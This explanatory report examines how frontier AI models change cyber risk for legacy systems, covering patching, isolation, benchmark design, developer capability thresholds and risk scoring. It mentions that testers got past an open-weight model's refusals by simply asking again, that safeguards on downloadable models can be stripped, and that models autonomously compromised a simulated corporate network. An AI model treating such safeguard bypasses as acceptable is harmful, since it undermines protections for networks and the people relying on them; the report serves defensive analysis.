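Finding flaws faster also means releasing more fixes. In spring 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". He argued that the software industry had for years put short-term gains ahead of resilient products, and that AI would now force it to correct the accumulated weaknesses quickly. One sign that the wave has begun is that Microsoft broke its own record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on Moody's findings.

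Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports advice that organisations should first patch whatever faces the public internet, then work inwards. They should switch on automatic updates, and use updates that don't interrupt service where suppliers offer them. Where that isn't possible, they should rank fixes by risk and accept some disruption. They should also improve their basic security, so that a break-in does less damage whatever its cause.

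Whitehouse makes an exception for systems that can't receive updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* quotes him as saying that organisations "will need to replace technologies, or bring them back within support", especially if outsiders can reach them. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports his warning that some legacy technology may no longer be viable if its owners can't secure it.

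In May, CISA was considering cutting the deadline for US federal agencies to install fixes from about three weeks to three days, according to Reuters. In the invented example, this would reduce the exposure window from 20 days to two. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, doubted that agencies could comply. He said that most organisations look for vulnerabilities once a week or once a month, and some only once a quarter. An organisation that scans monthly may not discover a flaw until long after a three-day deadline has passed.

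Owners can't install a fix until someone writes it, and much widely used software depends on volunteers. The ESRB doubts that open-source projects can produce updates as fast as AI finds flaws. By November, Anthropic alone had sent an average of seven or eight reports to each project that received any. Someone has to read every report, including those that turn out to describe an ordinary bug, as most of curl's recent reports did. The Center for Internet Security says that backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including curl's and one run by HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes.

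Each fix that maintainers publish can also reveal the flaw to attackers, so owners have limited time to install it safely. Those who can't keep up may be worse off for a while because more flaws are being found.

### How much time there is to prepare

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their strongest cyber models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

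Safeguards on the open models barely hindered AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, open-weight models would catch up between early August and early November 2026. AISI cautions against this inference because it doesn't know whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that open models may catch up in moving through networks well before they catch up in building exploits.

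The Australian Signals Directorate is less willing to count on a delay. It says the assumption of a lag of many months "is no longer safe" (iTnews, *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*).

A delay of four to seven months is long enough to install a fix, even at Moody's median of 87 days, but far too short to replace a bank's ledger or the controllers in a waterworks. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they can use the restricted models themselves. The ESRB wrote in July that Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing US export controls, and warned that European institutions couldn't rely on early access in future.

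### Whether attackers or defenders gain

The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term because they can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders have to run tests, wait for suppliers and keep services going. Over a longer period, it expects defence to benefit more, as it says happened with earlier technological shifts. This prediction rests on analogy, and the ESRB gives no date for the change.

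Anthropic also expects defenders to gain eventually. This is reasonable because a developer can search new code with a model before releasing it, which leaves fewer flaws for an attacker with the same model to find. Xiao and colleagues favour reducing the supply of flaws over patching faster, for instance by moving critical components to memory-safe languages or adding mitigations that block whole classes of exploit.

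These improvements help only the people who receive them. A browser updates itself within weeks, so its users could benefit soon after the developers do. The owner of a controller that its vendor no longer supports gets neither the cleaner code nor the new mitigations, while attackers' tools keep improving. Defenders could therefore gain an advantage overall even as unsupported systems continue to become more vulnerable.

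Others think new flaws and faster exploits distract from more ordinary weaknesses. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study how attackers use AI for its 2026 report, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Verizon concludes that AI has so far mainly automated and scaled up techniques that defenders already know how to detect (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise calls effective security controls the best line of defence.

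Evidence on weak logins supports this view, since an intruder with a valid password does not need Mythos Preview. Help Net Security reports that only 23% of the outside suppliers in Verizon's data had fully corrected gaps in multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions took close to eight months to fix.

Verizon's evidence is good for the period it covers, but it mostly reflects models that were much worse at building exploits. It also contradicts the ESRB less than it may seem to, because exploiting a published flaw is a common technique, and an AI system that does it faster and against more targets would count towards the 97.5%. The two sources disagree mainly over how much effort to spend on undiscovered flaws. Most owners of legacy systems should deal with known flaws and weak passwords first, since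 attackers can use them with or without the best models.

### Protecting systems that owners can't patch

An owner who can't repair a system can try to keep attackers away from it. Government guidance summarised in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* urges organisations to find out which of their systems are reachable from the internet and whether they need to be, and it singles out legacy systems and operational technology. Eurasia Review reports that attackers targeted exposed refrigeration controllers at roughly 700 French supermarkets, although the controllers don't need to be reachable by strangers to keep food cold.

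Isolation works however many flaws a system has, so it suits systems whose flaws nobody has counted. But connections tend to return, for instance when a technician wants to adjust a pump from home. Mythos Preview's successes in AISI's simulated industrial plant show that a model can sometimes use such connections. There is little evidence of how often isolation fails in practice, and an owner who believes a system is isolated should check it from the outside.

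When a system has to accept messages from other computers, a filter placed in front of it can block the dangerous ones. In principle, a filter that rejected overlong messages would have protected the FreeBSD servers without any change to their software. In the PaperCut campaign, a filter for web traffic stopped at least one attempt. Hundreds of other break-ins succeeded, but nobody has reported how many of those victims had a filter, so it is hard to judge how well filters work.

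A filter also needs a rule that separates harmful messages from harmless ones. Such a rule is easy to write if it only has to limit message length, but harder if the ledger accepts any account number, because a harmful request then looks exactly like a normal one. The bank would have to build a gateway that checks whether the customer owns the account, though this may still be much easier than changing the ledger.

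Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, argues that organisations should measure how quickly they can limit an attack instead of how quickly they patch. His suggestions include letting only approved programs run, giving each user and AI agent as few permissions as possible, and inspecting data before it leaves a machine. He cites an attack in September 2026 on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents acted on their own once inside. The institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but the response began 19 hours later, and containing the attack took another nine hours. Automatic responses would be faster but may shut down a payment system because of a false alarm. The ESRB warns that firms will have to weigh that risk against giving intruders more time.

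Only replacement removes the old system altogether, but it takes money and often several years. The NCSC's alternative, bringing the product back into support, is cheaper if the vendor still sells a newer version that runs on the same equipment.

AI might reduce the cost by translating old programs into safer languages. Moving C code to Rust should prevent most memory errors. Google has a very low rate of these errors in its Rust code, although that code wasn't machine-translated. A translation that imitates the C program line by line may rely in many places on Rust's "unsafe" code, which allows direct memory access, and lose much of the protection. Even a perfect translation would leave the logic flaws, and in a program like curl most vulnerabilities would probably remain. COBOL programs have few memory errors to begin with, so a bank that translates its ledger into Java mainly gains a program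 that more people can maintain.

There is little evidence on the errors that translation introduces. The nearest measurement is discouraging, since Dau and colleagues' model had a success rate of only 35% in translating Java into COBOL. Banks need to translate COBOL into Java, which is probably easier because models are trained on far more Java, and newer models may do better. But even if a model correctly translated 99% of the programs in a ledger of 1,000, ten would be wrong and nobody would know which ones.

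Some of the errors would be hard to notice. COBOL drops extra decimal places unless the programmer tells it to round. Interest of €10.519 therefore becomes €10.51 in the old ledger, but €10.52 in a translation that rounds. Across a million such accounts, the difference is €10,000 each time the bank pays interest. A model could also introduce a new vulnerability, as one proposed fix for curl would have done.

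A bank can catch many of these errors by running both versions on the same transactions and comparing the results. This takes time, because some rules apply only at the end of the year or to a handful of old accounts. The comparison also won't show how the new program responds to malformed or hostile input, because ordinary transactions don't contain any. The bank therefore has to test the translation's security separately, and keep the old ledger running and protected until both tests are finished.

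## How test results are turned into a measure of risk

A test score shows what a model did under the tester's conditions. To turn it into a measure of risk, someone has to combine it with how exposed a particular system is and how much damage an attack on that system would do. Researchers have built risk models that do this, but these still rely on expert judgement to relate scores to real attacks. No published test, company threshold or risk model seems to separate the effect of a target's age from the effects of the neglect and missing defences that often come with it.

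### Capability, exposure and expected harm

A model's capability is separate from a system's exposure, which depends on which flaws the system has, how long they go unfixed and whether an attacker can reach them. Expected harm is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would cause. A model might exploit a pump controller in every test, but the controller's exposure is low if the plant keeps it on an isolated network. If the pump only feeds an ornamental fountain, the expected harm is low even when the controller is connected to the internet.

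Public records from 2026 suggest that AI capability can rise without an equally visible rise in attacks. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared claims about AI and vulnerabilities with a decade of public records. The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But for flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The time vendors took to fix reported flaws also hardly changed.

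Attacks had already sped up before models could find flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues cite Mandiant's estimate that the average time from a fix to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. By 2025, the first attack came on average about seven days before the fix. The flat figures for 2026 may mean that defenders handled more flaws without falling behind, or that few attackers were using the new models in ways that show up in the records. Lbath and colleagues say the records aren't yet enough to tell which.

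### What each kind of test measures

| Kind of test | What a success shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Short security puzzle | The model has a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption | Large programs and long attacks |
| Reproducing a known flaw | The model can trigger a flaw that testers know is there | Searching code that may be sound |
| Searching for new flaws | The model found something nobody had reported | How many flaws it missed |
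| Building an exploit | The model can turn a flaw into control of a program | Finding the flaw and reaching the target |
| Cyber range | The model can link many steps across a network | Human defenders and, usually, the first break-in |
| Trial with human attackers | People achieve more with the model than without it | What the model can do alone |

Tests on known flaws often give the model more help than an attacker would have. Lee and colleagues, who built SEC-bench Pro, point out that some earlier benchmarks supply error reports or descriptions that can name the faulty function. Others give the model a single, narrow way to feed data into the program, so the model can succeed by altering that data without understanding much of the code.

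Grading can also reject valid answers. A common rule accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. If a model finds a second route to the same flaw, and the developers' fix blocked only the first, the input crashes both versions and is marked wrong. SEC-bench Pro uses a language model as the judge for this reason.

Searches for new flaws avoid most of these problems but can't show how many flaws a model missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate systems by the share of their reported findings that are correct. That share is a useful guide to how much checking the findings need, but a system whose only finding is one genuine flaw gets a perfect score even if it misses 99 others.

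Cyber ranges come closer to a whole attack, and AISI made its ranges considerably harder in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company with separate office, management and research networks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted attack path. The models started without login credentials and had to obtain a password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research section's main administrator account. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

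Zero Energy had automatic security software, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Because of these conditions, the result is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about what an intruder can do once inside. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

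Help Net Security adds that the range had no real users and none of the old equipment found in most company networks. Its results are therefore evidence that an agent can compromise a hardened network without old equipment, but not that a network with such equipment is easier to attack. It is reasonable to infer that it would be, since old machines often lack defences, but an agent might also waste time on unfamiliar equipment.

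AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. To measure that, testers would give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare their progress. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reports a study in which 62 Meta employees attempted simulated attacks with and without Meta's Llama 3 model. The study found no statistically significant benefit for novices or experts. Llama 3 was far weaker than the models of 2026, so the study is now useful mainly as a design to copy. Such trials matter because real attackers may direct a model throughout an attack, as the attacker who broke into the Mexican agencies did.

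### Why scores can mislead

A model may have read about the software flaws used in a test during its training. The problem is worse for old flaws because the best-known ones have been covered for years in articles, conference talks and published exploits. Testers can check for it by using flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, as OpenAI did with its newer version of ExploitBench.

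Flaws reported after a model's training data ends can also show that the model is reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ended. The input they supplied caused only a harmless error in the normal version of the program, but GPT-5.4 worked out how to turn the flaw into full control. It failed when they switched the mitigations back on.

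A score inflated by memory is most misleading for private software such as a bank's ledger, whose flaws nobody has published.

Risk also depends on the number of attempts and the budget. Even if a model rarely succeeds on a single attempt, it may be likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, unless the failures have a common cause, such as a flaw that nobody can exploit. A larger budget can also make success more likely. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety company Lyptus Research in which giving a model five times as many tokens raised the length of task it could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

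Safeguards can reduce a score to zero without changing the model's ability, as OpenAI's standard filters did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Even with filters off, models may refuse because of their training, as GPT-5.4 did 36 times in the same study. Other models stopped early after assessing a flaw as unexploitable. Results with safeguards on are closer to what an ordinary customer can do, but tests without them better indicate what someone could do with a stolen or unfiltered model.

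A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, and it can then show that a model has passed some level but not by how much. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the range. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings "as a floor, not a ceiling". That advice holds for models' skill on this range, but not for their chances against a defended company.

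Developers often test their own models, and they have an interest in the results because a high score can help sell a security product and a low one can justify a wider release. Lbath and colleagues checked how much their conclusions depended on self-reported results. When they kept only results with checkable details or independent confirmation, the date by which AI agents could find and confirm flaws without human help moved only from June to August 2025. The date by which agents could reliably check their own patches moved from October 2025 to September 2026. Self-reporting therefore seems a much smaller problem for the evidence on finding flaws than for the evidence on repairing them. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and Claude-based agents did much of the initial scoring, though two of the researchers checked every retained result.

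### Measuring ability by the length of a task

AISI combines results from many short tasks into a single measure, the length of task that a model can complete reliably. It first estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then runs the models and looks at how their success rate changes with task length. Suppose a model solves 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is one hour. The hour is the estimated time for a human expert, and the model may need only a few minutes.

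AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time:

horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated it at eight months, a figure that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated. By February 2026, using models released since late 2024, AISI had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. The change sounds modest, but it means that the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold.

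Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had put the horizon of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at these tasks, so the comparison exaggerates the jump, but probably not by enough to account for all of it.

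AISI couldn't calculate a reliable new doubling time because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. A model that solves every task could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges, because the models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The earlier doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so that trend doesn't depend on one unusual result.

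Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data on software engineering. The studies use different tasks and success rates, so their agreement is good evidence that progress is fast, but not that any one figure is exact. AISI still saw no sign of slowing in December.

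These horizons can't be converted directly into the time needed to attack a legacy system. An expert might need three weeks to understand an undocumented COBOL program. A model might need an hour because it reads faster, or it might fail entirely because nobody wrote down a rule needed to understand the program. AISI's exercises are self-contained and test skills such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications, so they can't show which outcome is more likely.

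### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI defined two levels for cyber-attacks in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

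A model is "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra included the attacks on a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Two successes don't show that Astra can compromise "many" critical systems, and it failed against every fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. Zero Energy fits the second definition better, because the models received only an objective and developed new techniques to reach it. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that this behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. That seems right, although the missing Windows defence and the router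 mistake weaken the case that the target was fully hardened.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyber-attack capability, but said it should be kept under review. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so a developer can withhold a model without having set a numerical threshold for its capabilities.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to measuring risk. In its February 2025 version, a model reached the main cyber threshold if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold if its help would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The newer threshold is closer to what the public cares about but harder to test, because the harm depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well their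 targets defend themselves.

None of these definitions includes the age of the target. OpenAI's emphasises hardened systems, which many legacy systems are not, so a model can be far from Critical and still exploit a program built without modern mitigations. Thresholds based on the strongest targets are sensible for deciding whether a model is exceptional, but a waterworks with a 20-year-old controller can't treat a lower rating as a sign of safety.

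A company's threshold also applies only to its own models. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, built complete browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. By then, restricting Mythos Preview could no longer prevent attackers from getting that level of ability.

### Measuring the exposure of a system

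Security teams had ways of ranking flaws long before these models appeared. The most common is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. In the widely used version 3.1, the basic score for a flaw whose effects stay within one system is

score = impact + ease of exploitation

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Total loss of secrecy, integrity and availability contributes 5.873 points. If an attacker can cause this over a network without a password, special conditions or help from a user, ease of exploitation adds 3.887 and the score is 9.8. If the attacker first needs an ordinary account on the machine, it adds only 1.835 and the score is 7.8.

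The basic CVSS score describes a flaw, not the system that contains it, so it is the same for a controller on the internet and one in a locked, unconnected cabinet. Owners can adjust the score for their circumstances, but public databases usually give only the basic version. The basic score also stays the same when an AI model reduces the skill or time an exploit requires, because it counts obstacles outside the attacker's control.

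Lbath and colleagues found that the share of new CVE entries scoring at least 7 rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The increase remained when they compared entries from the same issuing organisations and for the same types of flaw. The flaws people reported had evidently become more severe, but this doesn't show that attackers were using them.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) covers part of this gap by estimating the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. It bases the estimate on past attacks and on information such as whether exploit code is public. The score is designed for deciding what to patch this month, so a low score can mislead owners of a product that will never receive a patch. If a flaw has a 1% chance every 30 days, the chance of at least one observed attempt over ten years is about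 1 − 0.99^120, or 70%. This calculation is only illustrative, because the probability would not really stay constant for ten years and EPSS covers attempts against anyone, not one particular owner.

EPSS is trained on past attacks, from a time when many exploits needed an expert's time. If AI models make it worthwhile to attack obscure controllers, the scores for their flaws may stay low until sensors detect enough attacks for the system to adjust. EPSS gives no score to a flaw without a CVE entry, which excludes nearly every flaw in a bank's private ledger software.

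Lists of exploited flaws, such as CISA's, record confirmed cases rather than predictions. They are a good guide to what needs urgent attention, but a flaw may be missing only because nobody noticed the attack. Owners can use an inventory of legacy systems to see where to look, but they still have to find out what each system connects to and what would happen if it failed. The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that government departments were using at least 228 legacy systems, but that the government didn't know how vulnerable they were to cyber-attack.

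These assessments can go out of date quickly. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Engadget reports that the agency advised taking legacy systems offline and treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Haigh also cautioned that Zero Energy did not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

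### Models that estimate harm

The AI safety non-profit SaferAI made one of the most detailed attempts to connect test scores with harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine models of different kinds of attack. In simplified form, each one estimates

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers break an attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue. Human experts and language models acting as experts then estimate how a given benchmark score would change each part of the risk calculation. A computer draws many combinations of values from the ranges they give, which produces a spread of possible results instead of one falsely precise number.

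A risk estimate can include effects that a capability test misses, such as changes in the number of attackers and how often they try. In a hypothetical case, AI doubles the number of attackers, lets each make 50% more attempts and raises the chance of success from 4% to 6%. Expected harm rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5, although the chance of success rises by only half.

The weakest step is the one from benchmark scores to the experts' estimates. The two benchmarks SaferAI used, Cybench and BountyBench, have only 40 tasks each by Wang and colleagues' count, and neither compares old targets with new ones. Nobody has observed how many more ransomware attacks follow when a model solves five more tasks. The estimates are useful for comparing assumptions, but their totals shouldn't be read as forecasts.

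*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses more than 12,000 real attempts to misuse AI to identify seven typical kinds of attack, then examines which steps in each require the most resources. A model that removes the main demand on resources may make the whole attack worthwhile, but making an already easy step easier changes little. For legacy systems, one such demand might be a rare specialist's time, but the framework doesn't divide the seven kinds of attack by the age of the target.

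### A worked example

A much simpler calculation shows how capability and exposure combine. All the probabilities in this table are invented and apply to one attacker trying to exploit one flaw. The last column is the product of the other four.

| System | Flaw found | Exploit works | System reachable | Still unpatched | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained server | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
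| Unsupported device, isolated | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| Same device on the internet | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.225 |

The device is easier to exploit because it lacks modern mitigations, and it is always unpatched because its vendor has stopped issuing fixes. Connecting it to the internet makes a successful attack ten times as likely. The connected device is 25 times as likely to be compromised as the server, even though the attacker uses the same model against both and is equally good at finding flaws in each.

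If a perfect model found every flaw and built every exploit, the probabilities would become 0.05 for the server, 0.05 for the isolated device and 0.5 for the connected one. The isolated device, previously at greater risk than the server, would now be at equal risk. Faster exploits would also give the server's owner less time to patch. With the original model, if the server's chance of being unpatched rose from 0.1 to 0.3, its risk would be 0.027, higher than the isolated device's. Better models can therefore narrow the gap in risk between old and new systems while making both less safe.

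The calculation assumes that each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. Multiplying separate averages can give the wrong answer. For example, half of all servers might be well run, with a 0.2 chance of being reachable and a 0.02 chance of being unpatched, while the neglected half have chances of 0.8 and 0.18. The averages are 0.5 and 0.1, as in the table, and their product is 0.05. But the true share that is both reachable and unpatched is 0.074, because owners who leave servers reachable also tend to leave them unpatched.

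It also leaves out defenders who notice the attack, other flaws, repeated attempts, and intruders who use a stolen password. The least certain number may be the 0.05 for isolation. Lbath and colleagues found official advice to isolate systems that can't be patched, but they found no measurement of how well isolation works, and no study that tested any of the defences they reviewed against an AI attacker.

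Finally, the table leaves out the damage a successful attack would do. If a successful attack on the server would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $90,000. If the connected device controls a car-park barrier and its failure would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $22,500. The server deserves more attention in this case, even though an attack on it is far less likely to succeed.

### A test that would isolate age

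Comparing a model's results on an old system and a new one wouldn't show the effect of age, because the systems would differ in many other ways. The old one might be smaller, have better-known flaws or lack a mitigation that its owner could have added. A fair test would use systems that are similar apart from age, and give the same model the same budget and number of attempts on each.

Researchers could take two versions of the same file server, one from 2005 and one from 2026, and plant the same flaws in comparable parts of each. The flaws would be newly written, so no model could have memorised them. The researchers could then build each version with and without modern mitigations and test a model on all four builds. If the model did better on the 2005 version both with and without mitigations, something about the old code would be making it easier to attack. If its results differed only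 between builds with and without mitigations, the missing defences would matter and the age of the code would not.

The same design could vary other features common in old software, such as missing source code or a rare language. Researchers can't use planted flaws to tell how many natural ones remain in old code, so they would also need to run an open-ended search of both versions and have experts check the findings without knowing which version they came from. Published flaws in unsupported products would need a separate test, because the model's memory of those flaws is part of what the researchers want to measure.

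To detect a rise in success from 20% to 30% with the usual statistical standards, the test would need about 290 independent tasks on old software and 290 on new. At GPT-5.5's average cost of about $35 per ExploitGym task, one attempt at each would cost roughly $20,000. Running every task both with and without mitigations would double that. The main expense would be building hundreds of comparable tasks and getting old software to run.

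Nobody seems to have published such a test as of early December 2026. ExploitGym comes closest on mitigations because it repeats tasks with them on and off, but only for tasks the agent has already solved. SEC-bench Pro includes flaws from several years, so its results could be sorted by date, but models are more likely to have seen the older flaws in training.

The best evidence on the age of flaws comes from public records. Lbath and colleagues report that, among flaws of known age, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase was part of a general rise in reports, and the share of old flaws grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, age is known for just 2–3% of entries. The records also can't show whether the models were better at finding flaws in old code or people had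 pointed them at more of it.
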